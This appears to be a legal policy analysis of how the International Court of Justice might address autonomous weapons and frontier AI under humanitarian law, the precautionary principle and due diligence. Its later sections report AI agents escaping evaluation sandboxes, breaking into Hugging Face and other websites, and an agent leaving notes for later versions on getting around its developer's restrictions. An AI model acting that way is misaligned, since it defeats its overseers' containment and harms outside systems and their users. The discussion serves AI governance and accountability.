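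The judges could go further on systems designed to attack people. Even in an area without civilians, an attacker must spare soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A system that can detect a uniform but not a surrender would eventually break this rule. But a state might describe a narrow use, such as a gun that fires only at people who are firing, and claim that its sensors can distinguish them from soldiers who must be spared. If the judges lacked the evidence to test this claim, they might again say that such weapons are hard to reconcile with the law but stop short of a complete ban. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 would put the burden of proof on the state, but the Court does not have to follow it.

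### Proportionality and precautions

An attack is disproportionate if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Court said little about this rule in its 1996 opinion and would have to examine it in more detail for autonomous weapons. It would no doubt hold that the rule applies, but deciding when a person has to make the assessment would be harder.

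A commander who sends a drone against a particular tank in an empty field can weigh the harm before launch. If the commander instead tells it to search a district for tanks for six hours, one tank may be in a field and the next beside a school. The commander then has to judge the harm in advance without knowing where or when the drone will attack. As Jaymanne points out, nobody has a universal formula for proportionality that a programmer could install.

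The expert group's definition draws a similar line. According to the chair, it covers a system that is given a category of targets, such as tanks, and finds the individual objects itself, but not one used to attack a particular formation that personnel have identified. If the Court used this definition, it would deal mainly with cases in which commanders know least about what they will hit. It might require them to limit the area and duration of an attack so that their estimate remained valid, but it would be unlikely to set a maximum number of hours.

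The Court could probably give its fullest answer on the duty to take precautions. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A state would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible if it had never tested its system in conditions like those of the attack, or if it could have kept a communication link to the drone but chose not to.

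The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, so the Court would have to decide how far these duties are also customary law. It would probably treat the basic duties as customary, since many states and lawyers do.

It is much less clear whether a person must check every target. RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States and Russia got the expert group to remove from its draft a requirement that people check AI-selected targets. Türkiye said that references to human control did not require constant, direct control over a weapon. The judges might answer that a person must check targets when feasible, which would leave armies to argue about when that is. For example, an operator may have a minute to check a truck but almost no time to check a missile approaching a ship.

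The American definition of autonomous weapons that Jaymanne quotes includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, so using it would let the Court discuss whether the supervision works. An operator who cannot follow what the system is doing has little real chance to cancel an attack, even with a button for it.

### The appeal to public conscience

The Court would probably also consider the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at The Hague in 1899. It provides that where treaties do not cover a situation, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Jaymanne doesn't discuss it, although in 1996 the Court called it an effective way to address rapid changes in military technology.

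On a cautious reading, the Martens Clause means only that a weapon is not lawful simply because no specific ban exists. A more ambitious reading treats public conscience as a source of law that could itself forbid a weapon. Stop Killer Robots invokes "the dictates of the public conscience" in calling for a treaty, and the Pope and the UN Secretary-General have also asked for binding rules.

In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court relied on the Martens Clause to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, but it didn't derive a ban from the clause, even though the public had expressed strong views about those weapons. It would probably read the clause cautiously again, because a more ambitious reading would require the judges to decide whose conscience counts and how to measure it. If they did give the clause more force, they would do so for weapons that target people, since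 the moral objection to letting a machine kill a person has little to do with a system that shoots down missiles.

### The risks of asking and of waiting

On this analysis, the Court would very probably find no specific ban on autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States could then tell the expert group that the UN's principal court agreed with them, and governments with doubts about a treaty might use the opinion as an excuse not to support one. This could seriously harm the treaty effort while the group is still deciding whether to recommend a binding instrument.

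The damage depends partly on the question. Asking "Are autonomous weapons illegal?" could lead to headlines saying they are not. The draft above would also produce a list of duties, and opponents of a treaty who say existing law is enough would find it hard to reject an opinion on what that law requires. A gap in the law can also help supporters of a treaty, as it did in the negotiations to ban nuclear weapons, though that ban came 21 years after the Court's 1996 opinion.

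Waiting could also mean losing the chance to ban autonomous weapons before armies use them widely. The convention's parties banned blinding lasers at that stage in 1995, and the ICRC wants them to do the same with autonomous weapons. Activists cited by Africanews say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances, while the ICRC says the weapons are spreading fast. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that public information doesn't always show how far a person was involved in an attack.

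Wider use of autonomous weapons would not make it lawful to attack civilians, because states that attack civilians normally deny it or make excuses rather than claim a right to do it. Practice has more influence where the law is vague. If many armies let drones search for targets for six hours and few governments object, a later court may find it hard to say that six hours is too long. The United States and India have proposed that states exchange information about how they apply the rules. This could improve compliance, but it would also create a record of practice written largely by the states that have the weapons.

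Waiting seems riskier than asking now, provided the sponsors ask what the law requires and not only whether it bans the weapons completely. They would have to move quickly. If the Assembly sent the question in December 2026 and the Court took 19 months, as it did for its nuclear weapons opinion, the answer would arrive in July 2028, about four months before the expert group's two years end. If the Assembly waited another year, the answer would come too late to influence the group's recommendation, unless the Court moved much faster.

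## Frontier AI: loss of control, attacks by AI agents and the duty to prevent harm

In peacetime, no body of international law regulates frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in the detail with which humanitarian law regulates an army's attacks with autonomous weapons. If a company lost control of a frontier model, or the company's AI agents broke into someone else's computers, a court would have to start from states' general duties.

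### The argument that states must already regulate

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that these general duties already oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Druzin has also signed a public statement warning of that risk. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many AI experts think that AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how probable this is, but the probability is not zero.
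2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. The principle belongs to general international law, so it covers AI as well as pollution.
4. It obliges states to act and does not merely allow them to.
5. The right to life requires states to protect people from grave threats, even if the threat is uncertain, comes from a private company or affects people abroad.
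6. States must therefore pass laws on dangerous AI and supervise its developers.

The conclusion draws on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that require states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. It applies even though no human directs the threat, since the same court has held that states must protect people from natural disasters. But Druzin and colleagues do not discuss what form regulation should take, so a government could accept their whole argument and still claim that its existing laws are enough.

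*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people already have a right to protection from catastrophic AI harm, based partly on the ban on genocide. That ban is a poor basis for protection against accidents, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

### Is precaution a general rule?

The claim that precaution applies to every dangerous technology is the weakest part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues point out that states have written precaution into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and that world trade rules let governments provisionally restrict food imports when the evidence is insufficient. These examples show that precaution extends to public health. They also suggest that states adopt it subject by subject, and no treaty applies it to the risk of human extinction from AI.

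The article's footnotes record much of the contrary evidence. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 the seabed chamber saw only a "trend" towards precaution becoming customary law. The climate opinion has since made precaution part of due diligence, but it did so under the duty to prevent harm to the environment.

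The jurist James Crawford described a more modest reading, in which precaution justifies regulation without requiring it. That reading would still help a government that restricted AI and then faced a trade complaint. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

Druzin and colleagues would also make developers prove that their systems are safe before selling them. They concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In the pulp mill case, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from the precautionary approach.

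### How uncertain may the risk be?

The climate opinion requires more of a state as the probability and seriousness of harm increase, as Völkerrechtsblog explains. That approach is hard to apply to extinction. If 8 billion people are at risk, the expected loss of life depends almost entirely on the probability:

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000 deaths

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8 deaths

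The UN's scientific panel on AI says that no reliable estimate of the probability exists. Without one, the Court would find it hard to decide how much care to require, even though it doesn't calculate expected deaths.

Human rights courts have used two approaches to uncertain threats. When police fail to protect a particular person, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the police knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. For dangerous activities, it has required safeguards before anyone could identify a future victim. Druzin and colleagues cite examples involving a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes.

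The dangerous-activities approach suits AI better, but the comparison is imperfect. In the case about the rubbish tip near Istanbul, experts had warned of a methane explosion two years before it happened, and they understood how methane explodes. Nobody has a comparable account of how AI would cause human extinction.

The article also cites the complaint of Daniel Billy and other Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The case shows that the Committee can examine a threat that isn't imminent. However, the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could also argue that it still has time to protect people from AI, but it would need some reason to think that it would get a warning in time.

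Critics of precaution argue that regulation would sacrifice benefits that are certain, such as medical advances, to avoid harm that is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle calls for cost-effective measures, and that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The cost objection is therefore a better argument against excessive measures than against requiring states to take any. For example, requiring a company to isolate a dangerous test costs far less than banning its research.

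Duties to people abroad are also disputed. Druzin and colleagues consider it clear that the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion on cross-border environmental damage extends to AI, but the United States denies that the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people outside its territory. The dispute matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. An AI system that could kill everyone also endangers people in the country where its developer built it, and that country owes them protection whatever it owes to foreigners. Patients in a foreign hospital attacked by AI agents would depend much more on a duty to people abroad. China has not ratified the Covenant, so the argument against China relies on the right to life as customary international law.

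### Does the duty to prevent harm cover cyberattacks?

The best authority for the duty to prevent harm outside environmental law is the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania denied knowing about the mines that damaged British warships. The Court said that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but inferred that Albania knew because Albania watched the strait closely and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines.

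The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding study of international law and cyber operations, applies this rule to computers. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, reports that its experts unanimously endorsed a duty not to knowingly allow such use of a state's territory, but found no duty of prevention. More than a dozen states, including Germany, Japan and Costa Rica, treat due diligence in cyberspace as binding. Others say there is too little state practice to establish the duty. In 2015 a UN group of government experts said only that states "should" not knowingly allow such acts.

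Some lawyers see a wider set of duties. ELAC (2022), an Oxford research institute, describes a "patchwork" of obligations to prevent, halt and redress cyber harm. Ireland says it can be enough that a state "ought to have been aware" of a harmful operation. In a statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, it adds that a state can't monitor everything but must take feasible measures if it knows that people under its jurisdiction intend to carry out harmful cyber activities. That wording suits criminal hackers better than a company whose AI agents do something it never intended.

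The climate opinion could support a more demanding duty. In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen stresses that the judges did not address cyber operations, but he expects some states to borrow their reasoning. Under that reasoning, a government would have to look for risks, regulate private operators and consult other states before dangerous activities. Jensen thinks this would probably prohibit operations like Stuxnet, the malware planted in Iranian nuclear facilities. States that carry out such operations therefore have a strong reason to oppose applying the opinion to cyber operations.

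Jensen also worries that a duty to monitor networks would intrude on people's rights. This concern is a good argument against requiring governments to inspect everyone's internet traffic, but supervising the few companies that build frontier models would be much less intrusive. He goes too far in suggesting that any state could claim reparation for cyber harm if the duty were owed to the whole international community, because the Court reserved reparation for injured states.

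The table shows how the choice between these versions could affect a home state, meaning the state where the AI developer operates.

| Version of the duty | What triggers it | Must the state look for risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn experts | Knowledge that someone is using its territory for a harmful operation | No |
| Ireland | What the state knew or ought to have known | It need not monitor everything, but must act on an identifiable risk |
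| Climate opinion, if it applied to AI | Plausible indications of a serious risk | Yes, within its means |

The Court would probably confirm at least the *Corfu Channel* duty for serious cyber harm, since there is no obvious reason to exempt harm done through a cable from a duty that applies at sea. It is much less certain that the Court would add the full preventive duty. It could do so by treating the climate opinion as one application of a general rule, but it would have to explain why so many states speak cautiously about due diligence in cyberspace.

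### What the United States knew in July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of models' cyberattack capabilities. *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had reduced the models' refusals of cyber tasks for the evaluation. According to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (HSF Kramer, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials. The company had told law enforcement but could not identify the attacker.

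Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on the weekend of 18 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July. The FBI already had Hugging Face's report by then. So the US government knew about an intrusion, but nothing public suggests that it knew the source until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. Under the Tallinn experts' approach, the government would not have breached its duty. There is also no public evidence that officials were watching OpenAI's tests as closely as Albania watched the strait.

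A preventive duty would lead a court to ask why officials didn't know. Lowenstein Sandler cites a Reuters report that, in earlier tests, an agent had left notes for later versions on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The notes look like a plausible indication of risk, but the company knew about them and the government may not have. Officials could have learned of them if the law had required developers to report near misses. Such rules are rare. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's 2025 frontier AI law with the EU AI Act that lists the lack of near-miss reporting among the gaps.

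The United States could also have required companies to isolate tests of attack capabilities, monitor them continuously and tell the authorities at once if an agent escaped. A court might find these measures reasonably available, especially to a rich country with experienced cybersecurity agencies. But the court would have little foreign practice to cite. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

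The July intrusion would make an awkward international case anyway. The duty to prevent significant harm protects other states, and much of the harm may have stayed inside the United States because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. The known damage may also be too small to count as significant. If an American company's agents gained access to an Australian government portal, the injured party would clearly be another state, but Australia would still have to show that the United States had failed to take care and that the risk was serious. Altering welfare records or shutting down a service would be much stronger grounds for a claim than viewing a few pages.

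Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that due diligence "arguably" covers harm by AI agents, but that their acts are not directly attributable to a state and may be unpredictable. The climate opinion addresses the attribution problem, since a state can be responsible for its own failure to regulate a company. A government can also foresee that an agent might escape a poorly isolated test without predicting which website it will attack.

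Attribution is easier if a government runs the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute, whose AI agents also took unsanctioned action during evaluations, is part of the British state. Britain is therefore responsible for how the institute conducts its tests, and a state injured by one would not have to argue that Britain had failed to supervise a private company.

### What later incidents change

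Courts judge diligence by what a state knew, or should have known, at the time. The July intrusion therefore matters most for later cases. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Anthropic has since revealed that three of its models broke into three websites during tests. A home state can no longer plausibly call such an escape unforeseeable. If it leaves the same kind of test unsupervised and agents disable a foreign hospital, the claimant will be able to cite the earlier disclosures as evidence that the state knew, or should have known, of the risk.

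These incidents show that agents can leave a test and attack real systems without being told to. They are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, because they do not show that an AI system could permanently escape every attempt to stop it.

Domestic lawsuits may do little to clarify the law soon. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action "at this time", though he called for a legal framework for this kind of risk.

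### A question for the General Assembly

The following draft is an illustration:

> Under existing international law, including the duty to prevent significant harm and the right to life, what must a state do to prevent serious harm to people or other states from artificial intelligence systems that public or private bodies develop, test or use under its jurisdiction or control, including when a system acts outside its operators' instructions or control?

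The question mentions testing because the July agents caused harm before OpenAI had released the models to anyone. It covers public bodies so that the judges can address state laboratories. It leaves out extinction and the probability of a catastrophe, so the Court could answer from incidents that have already happened. It also doesn't accuse any state.

The question leaves out compensation because including it would lose the sponsors votes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that AI liability rules remain largely territorial even though harm can cross borders, and describes substantial political and economic barriers to a binding international regime. The Assembly could later ask about the consequences of a breach.

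The Court would first have to decide whether the duty to prevent harm reaches beyond the environment. If so, the rest of its opinion would probably follow the climate opinion. A state would have to assess the risks, or require developers to do so, before a test or release that could cause serious harm. The judges would probably leave the content of the assessment to national law, but they might say that it must cover what a system could do if it escaped, as well as what its developer wants it to do.

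They would probably also require supervision, because an unenforced law does not satisfy due diligence. A government would need the power to stop dangerous work, access to test results and staff who understand the tests. The Court would be unlikely to prescribe a particular agency or licence. A small country that hosts no developer could meet its duty with much less, perhaps by securing its public services and investigating attacks from its territory.

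The duty to notify would be clearest once a state knew that agents were attacking computers abroad. The state would have to warn the affected governments, as Albania should have warned ships about the mines. It could do this only if companies reported escapes quickly, so the duty would in effect require a domestic reporting rule. The Court might be more reluctant to require consultation before every risky test, because governments would fear exposing trade secrets and weaknesses in their defences.

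To support a duty to cooperate, the judges could cite the *MOX Plant* case, about a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal said that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the plant's risks. A similar duty for AI could cover incident reports and test methods. It would not require states to join a new treaty or share a model's code.

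None of this would generally prohibit building systems that people might lose control of. The Court could confirm some narrower prohibitions. Just Security notes, for example, that states may not use AI agents to interfere coercively in another state's affairs. But a government that let a company build a dangerous model under strict supervision would probably not be in breach merely because the model was dangerous.

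### Why the Court would not set a capability threshold

The Court would be unlikely to say how capable a model must be before a state has to restrict it. Customary law contains no such threshold, and judges who chose one would be making policy. The judges did use a figure in the climate opinion, 1.5°C, but it came from governments rather than from their own view of how much warming is acceptable. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* explains that the Court treated it as the primary agreed temperature goal under the Paris Agreement. The Court also noted that even 1.5°C of warming was not safe.

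Governments have not agreed on an equivalent threshold for AI. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed only the European threshold. The Court would have no legal reason to prefer either, and a test based on capabilities might be obsolete before the judges answered.

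A treaty could set the numerical threshold. Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* describes proposals to cap the computing power used to develop AI, the size of data centres or the size of individual training runs. He warns that a company could break the rules in one country and profit in another unless an international body provided oversight. States could put the basic prohibition in the treaty and let a technical body revise the threshold. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a model, because its parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without ratifying a new treaty.

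A court could also treat a non-binding threshold as evidence of what a careful state does, if a respected technical body published it and many governments adopted it. The UN's scientific panel could provide measurements but does not prescribe policy. The UN Secretary-General's proposal is closer to what is needed. It is a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

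### The American refusal

The United States opposes this kind of institution. President Trump rejected global control of AI at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 and said his government would instead watch AI closely through the Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

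Trump's speech does not cancel any duty the United States already has. It is also not a persistent objection to a customary rule, because he was attacking international control. American lawyers would need to argue separately that the duty to prevent harm has never covered AI. They could cite the speech as evidence that the state with the most important developers does not accept such a duty, and a careful court would have to take that evidence seriously.

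Relying on the Department of Justice may not satisfy a preventive duty. Unauthorised access to computers is an offence under American law, and the threat of prosecution may deter careless companies. But prosecutors usually act after a crime, while due diligence would require someone to check dangerous tests before the agents escape.

The refusal would probably do more damage outside the courtroom. The United States could withhold evidence about its developers and press other governments to vote against a request. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that leaders of more than 20 countries, not including the United States or China, had called for binding safety measures. Those countries would be enough to sponsor a resolution, but they are far short of the 78 votes that the nuclear weapons request received.
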